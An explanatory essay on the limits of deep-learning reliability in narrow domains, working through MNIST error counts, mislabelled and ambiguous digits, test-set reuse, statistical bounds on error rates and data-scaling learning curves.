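# Why deep learning falls short of complete reliability in narrow domains, from MNIST to safety-critical systems

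## Error rates, failure rates and the MNIST digits

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the digit it shows. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to train and compare programs that read handwriting. Most of these programs today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many thousands of adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to examples. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. Reading single digits is a narrow domain, meaning a task with a fixed, limited kind of input and output. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST, and researchers widely consider the set too easy for current work. Yet the best networks misread a few of the images.

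Alyssa Vance's LessWrong post *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) starts from those few errors. Vance writes that top models reach at most around 99.9% accuracy, and that designing for or measuring anything higher is not very practical because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful of them are ambiguous. She argues more broadly that benchmarks reward good average performance, while uses such as driving require a much stricter standard, which she estimates human drivers meet.

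An earlier version of her post gave the 99.9% without the explanation, and a commenter, gwern, objected that this is "pretty much 100%", since some of the images are hopelessly ambiguous and others are mislabeled. alyssavance replied that 99.9% is effectively perfect for some tasks but far from it for others, such as operating heavy machinery, and that most models, datasets and metrics are suited to the first kind. The two positions are compatible, and which one matters depends on what counts as an error, which images are included, and what unit of time is used.

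### How a network learns to read digits

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 brightness values. It computes a score for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the best score. In the simplest design, each score is a weighted sum of the 784 values plus a constant, so the classifier has 7,850 adjustable numbers, or weights. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared methods on MNIST and reported that this linear classifier got 12% of the test images wrong. A neural network adds layers of weighted sums between the pixels and the scores, with a nonlinear function after each layer, so that the middle layers can respond to features such as corners and the ends of strokes. LeNet-5, the network in the 1998 paper, had seven layers and 60,000 weights.

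Training fits the weights to 60,000 labelled images. A loss function measures how far the network's output for an image is from the desired output. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next image. LeNet-5 went through the whole training set twenty times. No one writes down what distinguishes a 7 from the other digits. The finished network's rule is whatever its weights compute, so an engineer has no specification to check it against line by line.

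The remaining 10,000 images form the test set, which the training program never uses. LeCun and colleagues explain that it has to be separate because the error rate in the field is what matters, and performance on the training images is a poor guide to it. LeNet-5's error rate fell to 0.35% on the training images but settled at 0.95% on the test images. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies of the training images lowered the test error rate to 0.8%, with 82 images still misclassified.

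The error rate is the share of inputs on which the network gives the wrong answer. People who work on reliability often count in nines, so 99% correct is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine means a tenth as many errors. LeNet-5 had just over two nines in 1998. alyssavance observed that top models stopped at three nines, which corresponds to ten wrong answers on the MNIST test set. She suggests, as a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, that each additional nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

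An error rate measures average performance over inputs drawn at random from some source. Worst-case performance is performance on the hardest inputs that can occur or that someone can find. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) explains the difference using the set of inputs on which a program fails. Verification checks whether that set is empty, while reliability estimation estimates the probability that an input met in use belongs to it. Finding one failing input shows that the set is not empty but does not give the failure rate. In one of the paper's examples, a small safety monitor may well have a fault, but the fault can only appear on inputs of 50 or more. Those inputs make up about 0.57% of the traffic, so the fault cannot affect more than about 0.6% of uses.

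The "worst-case reliability" that alyssavance estimates for human drivers is an average rate of a very severe kind of failure, calculated by dividing fatal mistakes by all the decisions that drivers make. This makes it easier to compare with an error rate than her wording suggests, though the two count different events.

### From errors per image to errors per hour

Safety engineers usually want to know how often a system fails per hour of operation, but a test set gives errors per image. A system that makes r decisions a second, each with error rate p, makes 3,600 × r × p errors an hour on average. A classifier that is 99.9% accurate and processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, therefore averages 36 errors an hour.

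Lohn (2020) calculates in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a component processing ten images a second needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in a thousand hours. One failure per thousand hours is the most lenient numerical target he lists for aviation, and the most lenient automotive target is a thousand times stricter. Because the unit matters, IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, has two scales: failures per hour for systems in continuous operation and failures per use for systems that act only occasionally. A digit reader with 99.9% accuracy looks respectable on the per-use scale but falls far outside the per-hour scale if it runs continuously.

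The hourly figure may overstate the danger. Successive camera frames of the same object are nearly identical, so errors tend to come in runs, and 36 errors may be a handful of episodes. A wrong answer on one frame also need not cause the surrounding system to do anything dangerous. The hourly figure still applies to a system that acts on every image separately.

### What a perfect score would show

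Suppose a network got all 10,000 test images right. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. The calculation of how large the rate could be is short. If each image independently has probability p of causing an error, the chance of seeing no error in n images is (1 − p)^n. Take the value of p at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

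(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher error rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so a clean result rules it out with 95% confidence. For 10,000 images, the bound is 0.0003. A perfect score on MNIST would therefore show only that the error rate is below 0.03%, or that accuracy is above 99.97%.

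*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula as a warning to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications, and gave it as valid for n above 30. The table applies the formula to several levels of accuracy. Its last column shows how many images a network would have to read without error before a tester could claim that accuracy with 95% confidence.

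| Accuracy | Expected errors in 10,000 images | Errors at ten images a second | Error-free images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 360 an hour | 300 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 36 an hour | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | one every 17 minutes | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | one every 2.8 hours | 300,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | one every 28 hours | 3 million |
| 99.999997% | 0.0003 | about one every 1,000 hours | 100 million |

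A test result with no errors also becomes less useful for telling good systems from better ones as errors become rarer. Kaur (2026) works this out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests in which people try to draw harmful outputs from AI models. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, that result is 0.77 times as likely under a harm rate of 0.1% as under one of 0.05%, so it hardly helps distinguish the two rates. Similarly, a network that errs once in 100,000 images has a 90% chance of a perfect score on MNIST, and one that errs once in a million has a 99% chance, so a perfect score would be very weak evidence of which network was being tested.

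The 3/n rule requires, as Kaur states, that the trials be approximately independent and that the test inputs represent those of actual use. MNIST fits the first condition poorly because many of its test images share a writer. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced every digit to its writer and found that 4,999 of the test images come from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau. The other 5,001 come from a pool of 250 high-school students. If an error depends on how someone writes a 7, a classifier will get all of that person's 7s right or all of them wrong, and the number of independent trials is closer to 298 writers than to 10,000 images. With 298 trials, a perfect score would still allow for about one person in a hundred to have handwriting that causes errors. However, Yadav and Bottou describe the Census images as very clean and say they contribute little to the total error.

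If a network makes ten errors on 10,000 images, its error rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.06 percentage points, by the standard formula that Yadav and Bottou use. The formula is only approximate at such small counts. It also assumes that researchers use the test set once, but hundreds of publications report results on the same 10,000 images. Choosing the best of many networks on one test set makes the winner look more accurate than it is. Ranking two networks is easier than measuring either one's error rate, because both are tested on the same images. As few as four additional errors can be enough to conclude that one network is worse.

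To measure how much all this reuse distorted the figures, Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the 50,000 lost images of the original 60,000-image test set, of which its makers had distributed only 10,000. Networks trained on MNIST did slightly worse on the recovered digits. The error rate of the best network they tried rose from 0.24% to 0.32%, and that of a LeNet-5 variant from 0.82% to 1.08%, while the ranking of the networks barely changed. They conclude that reuse did distort the figures, but much less than people had feared. Even that may overstate the effect, since every network was tested on the same two sets, and the familiar 10,000 images could just be a little easier than the rest.

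The recovered digits also bear on one half of the argument on LessWrong, that the test set is too small. A perfect score on all 60,000 test images would lower the bound from 0.03% to 0.005%, and people could collect more handwriting if they paid for it. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem of ambiguous images, because it would include more of them.

### Three meanings of complete reliability

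To call a digit reader completely reliable can mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

One of the three is a perfect test score, meaning no errors on the 10,000 test images. Anyone with the files can check this in seconds, without statistics. It is the weakest of the three because a program that stored the test images and their labels in a table would pass. If an image is mislabeled, a program must give the wrong answer to get a perfect score.

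Another possible goal is to make no errors on future digits. This means an average error rate of zero, which is meaningful only for a specified population of writers, set of forms and type of scanner. MNIST, for example, uses digits written by Census employees and students, each scaled to a standard size and centred. Testing on more samples can lower the upper bound on the error rate but can never bring it to zero. Some people will also write a 4 that could equally be a 9, and no person or machine can always tell which digit they meant. In practice, the goal has to be an error rate below a stated figure.

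The last standard is no errors on legible images, meaning any image that a person would read with certainty. This excludes ambiguous digits by definition, so people can meet the standard, which shows that it is not absurd. LeCun and colleagues judged some of LeNet-5's 82 errors genuinely ambiguous and several perfectly identifiable by humans, and only the identifiable ones count against the network here. In every other respect the standard is much stricter. It covers images that no writer would ever produce, such as a clear 3 with a few pixels changed, and a single failure violates it. A network could err on fewer than one in a million future digits and still fail on a great many legible images, provided that almost no actual handwriting looks like them. The standard is also hard to state exactly. With 256 possible brightness values for each of 784 pixels, the number of possible images is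 1,889 digits long, and nobody has a formula that picks out those a person would read with certainty.

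## What the last errors on MNIST are

In 1998 a linear classifier misread about 1,200 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The lowest count reported since is nine. Most of the drop came early, with LeNet-5 down to 82 errors by 1998. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) lists a neural network with 42. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) gives later records equivalent to error rates of 0.23% in 2012, 0.21% in 2013 and 0.18% in 2018.

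An, Lee and colleagues (2020) then reported an error rate of 0.09% in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, using an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on each image. Other ensembles have come close, with 0.16% in *Efficient-CapsNet* (2021) and 0.13% in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*. *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning* (2023) still lists 0.09% as the state of the art.

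According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the best models get all but "a few pathological test instances" right. That fits the record, but an ordinary good network misses about thirty images, and those may not all be pathological. A test error means only that the network's answer differs from the recorded label. The network may have misread a clear digit, the label may be wrong, or the image may not settle which digit the writer meant.

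### How the record reached nine errors

An and colleagues used convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters across the image. They trained 30 networks, each from different random starting weights, for each of three designs, with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. Each network went through the training set 150 times, with the images randomly shifted and rotated. From the 50th pass onwards, the networks averaged 99.67% to 99.69% accuracy, depending on the design, or about 32 errors on the 10,000 test images.

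Voting improved on this. A thousand randomly drawn trios, each with one network of every design, averaged 99.80% accuracy. In ensembles of nine, the three networks of each design voted first, and the three winning answers went to a second vote. These ensembles averaged 99.81%, so a typical ensemble of either kind made 19 or 20 errors.

To get down to nine errors, An and colleagues ranked the trios of each design by accuracy on the test images, kept the ten best of each design, and combined one trio from each. The combinations averaged 99.86%, and the best scored 99.91%. An and colleagues openly present this as a best case, but *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning* repeats the figure without that qualification.

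The test images also influenced the result before any voting. A network's test score varies during training, and for the design with 5-pixel filters, the best and worst scores after the 50th pass were, on average, 17 images apart. For the ensembles, An and colleagues saved each network at the point where it did best on the test set. For the 5-pixel design, this choice raised the average score from 99.68% to 99.76%, or about eight images, although the networks had learned nothing extra. Even the typical 99.80% is therefore slightly inflated.

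Choosing the best of many ensembles by their test scores can make the winner look more accurate than it is. Suppose that an ensemble's answers on ten of the test images are effectively coin tosses. The average ensemble then misses five of them, and the chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024. Ten trios of each design can be combined in a thousand ways, so there is a better than even chance that at least one combination gets all ten right. On new images of the same kind, that combination would miss half on average. The real combinations share many of their networks, so searching through them is less effective than this, but the bias is in the same direction.

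Keysers warned of the problem in a 2006 paper. MNIST has no separate set of images for choosing between versions of a system, and researchers tended to try several versions on the test images and report the best. They can avoid this by holding back some of the training images for making choices and using the test images only once, as some groups did. The 99.91% result shows that some combination of these networks can match 9,991 of the recorded labels, but the average of 99.80% is a better guide to how the method would perform on new digits of the same kind.

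### Scores on the recovered digits

The 50,000 test digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered give some idea of the size of the correction, since nobody had been able to choose a network by its score on them. The LeNet-5 variant and more modern designs had higher error rates on the recovered images than on the usual ones. Yadav and Bottou found that the error rate rose from 0.37% to 0.53% for VGG-11 and from 0.41% to 0.51% for ResNet-18, both standard convolutional networks. VGG-11 did slightly better than ResNet-18 on the usual images and slightly worse on the recovered ones, but both differences are well within the margin of error.

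The error rate of every convolutional network they tested rose by between 13% and 43% of its original value. If An and colleagues' typical ensemble behaved the same way, it would make 23 to 29 errors in 10,000 instead of 20. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that state-of-the-art accuracy on fresh MNIST-like digits is nearer to 99.75% than to 99.91%.

The usual test set is also easier because nearly half of it is clean Census Bureau writing. If the typical ensemble made no errors on that half, all 20 of its errors would be on the high-school students' writing, and its error rate there would be 0.4%, twice the published average. The 99.8% accuracy therefore partly reflects the decision of MNIST's makers to use equal shares of neat and untidy writing. They had good reason to do so, since systems trained only on Census writing had done far worse on the students' digits in 1992. The recovered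 digits have about the same mix, so the mix does not explain why networks did worse on them.

### Labels that people reject

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets, including MNIST. Having people check every label in the larger datasets would have cost too much, so the researchers first used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious labels.

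For MNIST, the method starts with a small convolutional network trained on the training images. The researchers then trained it further on parts of the test set, so that for every test image they had a probability for each digit from a version of the network that had not trained on that image. From these probabilities the method estimates how often images of one digit carry the label of another, which gives an estimate of the number of wrong labels. To decide which images to flag, it calculates a margin for each one:

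margin = P(recorded digit) − highest P(any other digit)

A margin near −1 means the network gives a different digit a probability close to 1. The method flagged the 100 images with the lowest margins.

Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then judged each flagged image independently. They saw clear examples of the recorded digit and of the digit the network predicted, and chose whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. A label failed if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Of the 100 labels, 85 passed, so most of the flags were mistakes by the network. On ten of the 15 images whose labels failed, a majority chose the network's digit. On three, a majority chose "neither", and on two there was no majority.

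Fifteen in 10,000 is 0.15%, the lowest rate of the ten datasets. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had nearly 6%. But 0.15% is still higher than the record error rate on MNIST. A reader who identified every digit correctly would disagree with the recorded label on the ten images with a clear correction, and perhaps on the other five, and so would score between 99.85% and 99.90%, slightly below the best reported ensemble's 99.91%.

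That ensemble made only nine errors, so it must have given the recorded digit on at least one of the ten images where most workers saw a different one, and on at least six of all fifteen. Choosing ensembles by their test score rewards agreement with the recorded label, whether or not it is right. Networks can also learn a labelling mistake if it recurs in the training data, and *Confident Learning* (2019) reports "blatant label errors" in the MNIST training set too. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the wrong test labels more often than smaller ones.

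The ensemble may also have been right and the workers wrong. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that MNIST's labels come from the writing process itself. A digit that someone meant as a 7 is therefore labeled 7, even if most other people see a 1. For a machine that reads forms, the intended digit is the one that matters. Keysers takes the opposite view of one test image labeled 9, writing that one might prefer a classifier that calls it a 4, even though that counts as an error. "Names every digit truly" is therefore imprecise, and the ceiling of 99.85% to 99.90% applies to a reader who judges digits by how they look to most people.

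The ceiling could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The workers saw only the flagged images, so they would have missed any wrong label that the small network happened to agree with. Any such labels would lower the ceiling. Crowd majorities can also err, and Northcutt and colleagues warn that even a correction that all five workers agreed on is sometimes mistaken. Restoring a label that the workers wrongly rejected would raise the ceiling.

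*Bayes-TrEx* (2020) reports a much higher count. Its authors looked through the 84 test images that one classifier got wrong and judged 60 of them to be mislabeled. If that were right, a perfect reader would score at most 99.4%. An and colleagues' single networks average 99.68%, so they would have to agree with at least 28 of the 60 supposedly wrong labels. Many of the 60 were probably ambiguous digits on which the authors sided with the classifier. The Mechanical Turk count is more trustworthy because it rests on five independent judgments per image rather than the authors' own.

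### Digits that do not settle the answer

Some labels are neither right nor wrong in any way that a reader could discover. Keysers gives examples from the test set where a 3 and a 5, a 4 and a 9, or an 8 and a 9 cannot be told apart from the image alone. Irreducible error, also called Bayes error, is the error that no classifier can avoid because the input does not determine the answer. If P(k | x) is the probability that the writer of image x meant digit k, the best possible classifier picks the most probable digit, and its error rate is the average over all images of

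1 − max P(k | x)

A clear digit adds nothing to this average, while an image that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 adds one half. Ten such images in every 10,000 would cause five unavoidable errors on average, limiting expected accuracy to 99.95%. A network can exceed that accuracy on one fixed test set if its guesses happen to be right, but not over a long run of new digits.

Nobody can calculate the true figure for MNIST, because each image has one writer and one label, and the probabilities are unknown. Human error rates are an indirect guide, and the published numbers vary. Keysers quotes an estimated human error rate of 0.2% on MNIST, but adds that nobody had measured it on the whole test set. If the estimate is right, people make about 20 errors in 10,000 images, the same as An and colleagues' typical ensemble.

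*An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites a human error rate above 1.5% on the NIST digits from which MNIST comes. Its authors also tried reading the digits in EMNIST, a larger and newer collection, and still got more than 1.5% wrong after a few days of practice. Their program, which compares each image with stored examples, got about 0.5% wrong. They thought the EMNIST images looked more like assorted shapes than handwriting, so the result may not carry over to MNIST. Still, it shows that a program can read digits more accurately than people. A program with 240,000 training examples may pick up cues to the intended digit that a person would miss.

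The most detailed evidence on where people disagree comes from Pavlovic and colleagues, who collected new judgments on 3,045 MNIST images. Because most MNIST digits are easy and would have shown little, they used a small network to select the images. They trained it on MNIST for five passes and measured its confidence in each image's recorded digit and how much that confidence fluctuated. They then sampled easy images, images the network kept getting wrong, and images on which its confidence fluctuated.

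Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 people in France, Germany and the United States to judge this set and a second one of computer-generated digits. Each person judged about 70 images, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Asking about each digit separately stops people from settling on the first plausible answer. The team excluded anyone who misread any of the three perfectly clear digits included in the task. On average, six people judged each image.

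The participants were unanimous on 60% of the MNIST images. For about 3%, the majority chose a different answer from the recorded label. The researchers had expected that people from different countries might read a 1 or a 7 differently, but found no notable regional differences.

These percentages come from a sample rich in difficult images, so they are not direct estimates for MNIST as a whole, but they do give a lower bound. Three per cent of 3,045 is about 90 images, or 0.13% of the full 70,000, and images outside the sample could only add to that. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar 0.15% in the test set by a different method, which lends some support to both figures.

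Networks tend to fail on the images that people find doubtful. A version of LeNet trained on 2,131 of the images people had judged got 94% right when people had agreed unanimously on the digit and 72% when they had not. Wrong labels or ambiguous images can't explain the 6% it misread despite unanimous agreement. That error rate is far higher than on ordinary MNIST because the training set was tiny and the selected images were difficult.

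### Errors that are the network's own

When gwern objected that 99.9% is as good as perfect on MNIST, he added that he did not know how many of the remaining errors were on images whose labels a person would find obviously right. The fifteen labels that failed the check allow a rough answer. At most fifteen of a network's errors can be on those images, so subtracting 15 from its error count gives the smallest possible number of errors on images whose labels either passed the check or never looked suspicious.

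| System | Errors in 10,000 | Smallest number on undisputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 with distorted training images (1998) | 82 | 67 |
| Single network by An and colleagues, average | 32 | 17 |
| Typical ensemble by An and colleagues | 20 | 5 |
| Best ensemble by An and colleagues | 9 | 0 |

Gwern's objection holds for the best ensemble, whose nine errors could all be due to bad labels, but not for an ordinary network, which makes at least half of its errors on images with undisputed labels. Some of those images may still be ambiguous, because a label counted as undisputed even if only three of the five workers agreed with it. The last column may therefore include ambiguous digits as well as clear ones.

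Comparing networks helps to separate the two. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* trained 96 networks in three closely related designs. They all gave the same answer on 9,912 of the test images. Only 14 images were misread by most of the networks, and only five by all of them. The 14 need not be the same images as the 15 with failed labels, but the similar numbers suggest that MNIST has about 15 images that are hard for most networks. They also suggest that a network's other errors are on digits that most networks of its kind can read. Keysers had found a similar pattern in four very different systems, which made between 42 and 63 errors each but had only eight in common.

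A correct answer from one network does not prove that an image is legible, because some networks will get an ambiguous digit right by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation if most of a large group of networks get it right, though networks trained on the same data may all favor the same answer. The best estimate from these figures is that a good single network misreads about ten to twenty legible digits in the 10,000 test images, and a typical ensemble misreads a handful.

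alyssavance replied to gwern that whether a handful of errors matters depends on the use, and gave heavy machinery as an example. Five errors in 10,000 images is an error rate of 0.05%, which at ten images a second is still 18 errors an hour. Counting all 20 of the ensemble's errors, the figure is 72 an hour. Excluding every excusable error therefore improves reliability by less than one nine, which would require a tenfold reduction in errors.

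Some errors are also fairer to excuse than others. A wrong label is a fault in the test, and correcting it gives a more accurate estimate of how the network will perform in use. Ambiguous digits will also appear in use. No classifier can be blamed for misreading one, but a machine that acts on the misreading does as much damage as if the digit had been clear.

Networks also misread legible digits, and these errors depend partly on chance. *Capsule Networks with Max-Min Normalization* (2019) lists the misread images for three networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They made 20, 20 and 23 errors, and digits with missing pieces were the hardest to read. An and colleagues' networks with 5-pixel filters averaged 24 errors each at their best point in training, but 21 when three of them voted. Voting can remove an error only if the other two networks did not share it, so about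 three of each network's errors came only from its random starting weights and the random order and distortion of its training images.

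## Why training leaves errors even when the labels are right

A good single network misreads perhaps ten to twenty legible digits in the MNIST test set. Those images are clear and their labels are right, so the cause must lie in what the network learned from its 60,000 training images. The obvious remedy is more training images. To find out how much they help, researchers train the same kind of network on larger and larger sets of examples and plot the error rate against the number of examples. The plot is a learning curve, and it often follows a simple formula:

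error = a × n^(−b) + e0

Here n is the number of training examples, e0 is the irreducible error, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. More data shrinks only the first term, the reducible error, and b determines how quickly.

### What ten times fewer errors cost

If reducible error falls as a power law in the number of training examples, with exponent b, cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/b) times as many examples. That is 100 times as many at b = 0.5 and about 720 times as many at b = 0.35. Theorists had mostly derived exponents of 0.5 or 1.

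Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the exponents for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained leading networks of the time on growing portions of one dataset per field, enlarging the networks so that they were never too small for the data. In every field, the error fell as a power of n, usually with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.35. Language modelling had the lowest exponents, but there the researchers measured the loss instead of counting wrong answers. The table gives the results for wrong answers, with the increase in data needed to cut the error tenfold, calculated from each exponent.

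| Task | Exponent b | Data needed for a tenth of the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, right answer not among the five best guesses | 0.488 | 110 times |
| ImageNet photographs, best guess wrong | 0.309 | 1,700 times |
| Speech, per character | 0.299 | 2,200 times |
| German to English translation, per word or piece of a word | 0.128 | 65 million times |

Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowers the whole curve but doesn't change its slope. Two quite different designs for language modelling had nearly identical exponents. A new design therefore gives a one-time gain, and further data reduces error as slowly as before.

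If errors on handwritten digits fell with the theorists' exponent of 0.5 as training data grew, cutting misread legible digits from ten per 10,000 to one would take 6 million training images. With an exponent of 0.35, it would take 43 million. Datasets of either size are conceivable. But the accuracy of 0.99999997 that Lohn calculated for aviation requires about 33,000 times fewer errors than ten per 10,000. Even with an exponent of 0.5, that would take 67 trillion training images, or about 8,000 digits from every person alive.

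Such figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the measurements. On ImageNet, networks did little better than guess until they had about 25 pictures per category, and the largest training set had 800, so the measured slope covers only a 32-fold increase in data. Hestness and colleagues also did not reach the irreducible error in any real application. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) later confirmed that power laws fit the error well in many vision and language datasets, over certain ranges of data and network size. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended the curves to estimate how much data each field would need to reach a target accuracy, and language needed the most. The shape of the curve is well supported within the measured range, but there is very little evidence about what happens at error rates 1,000 to 10,000 times lower.

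### Cases too rare to learn

One reason for slow progress is that some kinds of input hardly ever turn up. Suppose that a certain way of writing a 7 has probability q. The chance that it is absent from n training images is

(1 − q)^n

A handwriting style that occurs once in 20,000 digits has a 5% chance of being absent from a training set of 60,000 images. The chance is 37% for a style that occurs once in 60,000 digits and 94% for one that occurs once in a million. A single missing one-in-a-million style would cause only one error per million digits. But if a thousand styles each occurred once in 60,000 digits, about 370 of them would be absent, and together they would make up 0.6% of all future digits.

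Rare cases alone can produce a power law. Imagine a learner that gets every type of input right once it has seen an example and gets all other types wrong. After n examples it has probably seen the types that are much more common than 1 in n and missed those that are much rarer, so its error rate is roughly the combined probability of all types rarer than 1/n. Now let the k-th most common type have a probability proportional to k^(−s), with s above 1. Types rarer than 1/n then begin at a rank proportional to n^(1/s), and adding up their probabilities gives an error rate proportional to n^(−b), where

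b = 1 − 1/s

If a type's probability is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, b is 0.5. The ImageNet exponent of 0.309 would correspond to s = 1.45, a distribution in which rare types carry more of the total probability. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a toy model that can produce learning curves with any positive exponent. A power law does not prove that rare types are the cause, since other mechanisms could give the same curve.

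The calculation suggests that a narrow domain should be easier if its list of types is finite. A large enough training set will then contain every type, and the error will fall much faster than a power law. This might be true for a machine that reads one printed font, but probably not for one that reads handwriting, because people keep miswriting characters in new ways.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, as pictures of birds include many species seen from many angles. A learner may be unable to classify a subpopulation until it has seen at least one member. A training example that is the only one of its kind may belong to a subpopulation with a frequency near 1 in n, where n is the number of training examples, or it may be an outlier. The subpopulation will come up again in use, while the outlier will almost never recur.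 One example is not enough to tell which it is, so a learner has to memorise the labels of both kinds to reach the lowest error rate.

He gives a numerical example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the k-th most common subpopulation is 1/k as frequent as the first. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that failed to fit any of them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner. With ten equally common classes, even the best learner would get about 15% of new inputs wrong. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation roughly equals the share of new inputs from unseen subpopulations, so about 17% of new inputs come from subpopulations that were not in the training data. The learner can only guess the class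 of these inputs, and a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times out of ten.

Every label in that example is right and no input is ambiguous, yet no training method could do better with the same data. Networks learn labelling mistakes for the same reason. If the only example of a strange 4 is labelled 9, the network has no similar example with the right label to learn from.

Feldman cites some evidence from training methods that protect privacy by limiting what a network can retain about any single example. On MNIST, a network trained privately reached 98% accuracy, while the same network trained normally reached 99.2%, so the error rate more than doubled. Private training also adds random noise to the learning process, which could account for some of the extra errors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, warns that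 it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Real networks can also do better than Feldman's learner if they can infer an unseen type from related ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare features can help with new combinations of them. For example, a network that had separately learned an unusual form of 7 and an unusual slant might then read a 7 with both.

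### Ways to improve on the curve

The learning curve describes what happens when engineers keep adding random examples of the same kind. They can often do better by adding examples of other kinds.

Augmentation means altering training images in ways that do not change their labels. An and colleagues tested its effect on MNIST with 30 networks for each version. Without augmentation, their networks with 5-pixel filters averaged 32 errors on the 10,000 test images. Random shifts of up to a fifth of the image's width or height cut that to 28, rotations of up to 20 degrees to 27, and the two together to 24. The researchers appear to have saved each network at the point in training when it scored best on the test images, which would make all four averages too low.

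If all these errors were reducible, the fall from 32 to 24 would equal the gain from having 1.8 times as many training images at b = 0.5, or 2.3 times as many at b = 0.35. But the augmented networks were trained on 9 million different images over 150 passes, 150 times the original number. Shifted and rotated copies evidently reduce errors much less than the same number of digits from new writers would. Augmentation adds only the kinds of variation that an engineer thinks of, so it does not supply unfamiliar ways of writing a 7.

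Engineers can also choose which examples to train on. Once a network reads ordinary digits well, another ordinary digit teaches it almost nothing, so most of a random sample adds little. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows in theory that discarding the least useful examples, if they are ranked well enough, could make the error fall exponentially with the number kept. In experiments on ImageNet and two smaller image collections, the error fell faster than a power law. But *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example cannot beat the power law when they keep 30% or less of the data, because performance drops sharply there. Selection also requires collecting a large pool first, and it cannot supply rare types of example that the pool lacks.

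A system already in use provides a much larger pool of images. A digit reader that processes ten images a second handles about 315 million a year, so a style that occurs once in a million digits will come up about 315 times. Adding those images to the training set could fix the problem if someone notices the errors. A misread digit on a cheque may lead to a complaint, but many mistakes go unnoticed.

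These methods help to explain a remark by Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each nine takes about the same amount of work, which is also alyssavance's rule of thumb. On the learning curve, however, each nine takes at least 100 times as much data as the one before if b is 0.5 or lower. Both can be true because work includes more than collecting data. A team that spends a year on each nine may redesign the network one year and hunt for failures the next, and each of these moves the team to a better curve. The rule could even hold for data if the error fell exponentially, since every tenfold cut would then take the same number of additional examples. But Karpathy's remark is a summary of experience, and a team may not always find another improvement.

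### A task with one bit of memory

On MNIST one can always suspect the image or the label. Researchers have therefore also trained networks on tasks where a simple rule fixes every answer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, chose one of the simplest. The network reads a string of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction w means "write this bit", i means "ignore this bit", and r means "read back the last bit written". In the string

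w 1 i 0 i 0 r ?

the answer is 1, because the two zeros follow ignore instructions. In

w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r ?

it is 0, since the second write replaced the first.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on strings of 256 instructions. About 80% were "ignore", and the rest were divided equally between "write" and "read". On new strings of the same kind, the transformers could appear to have learned the task perfectly. The researchers then tested them on sparse strings, in which 98% of the instructions were "ignore", and on dense strings, in which only 10% were. All of these strings could have occurred in training, but many were extremely unlikely to. The transformers made scattered errors on both kinds. The number of errors depended on the random starting weights, and even on when in the training run the researchers tested the network.

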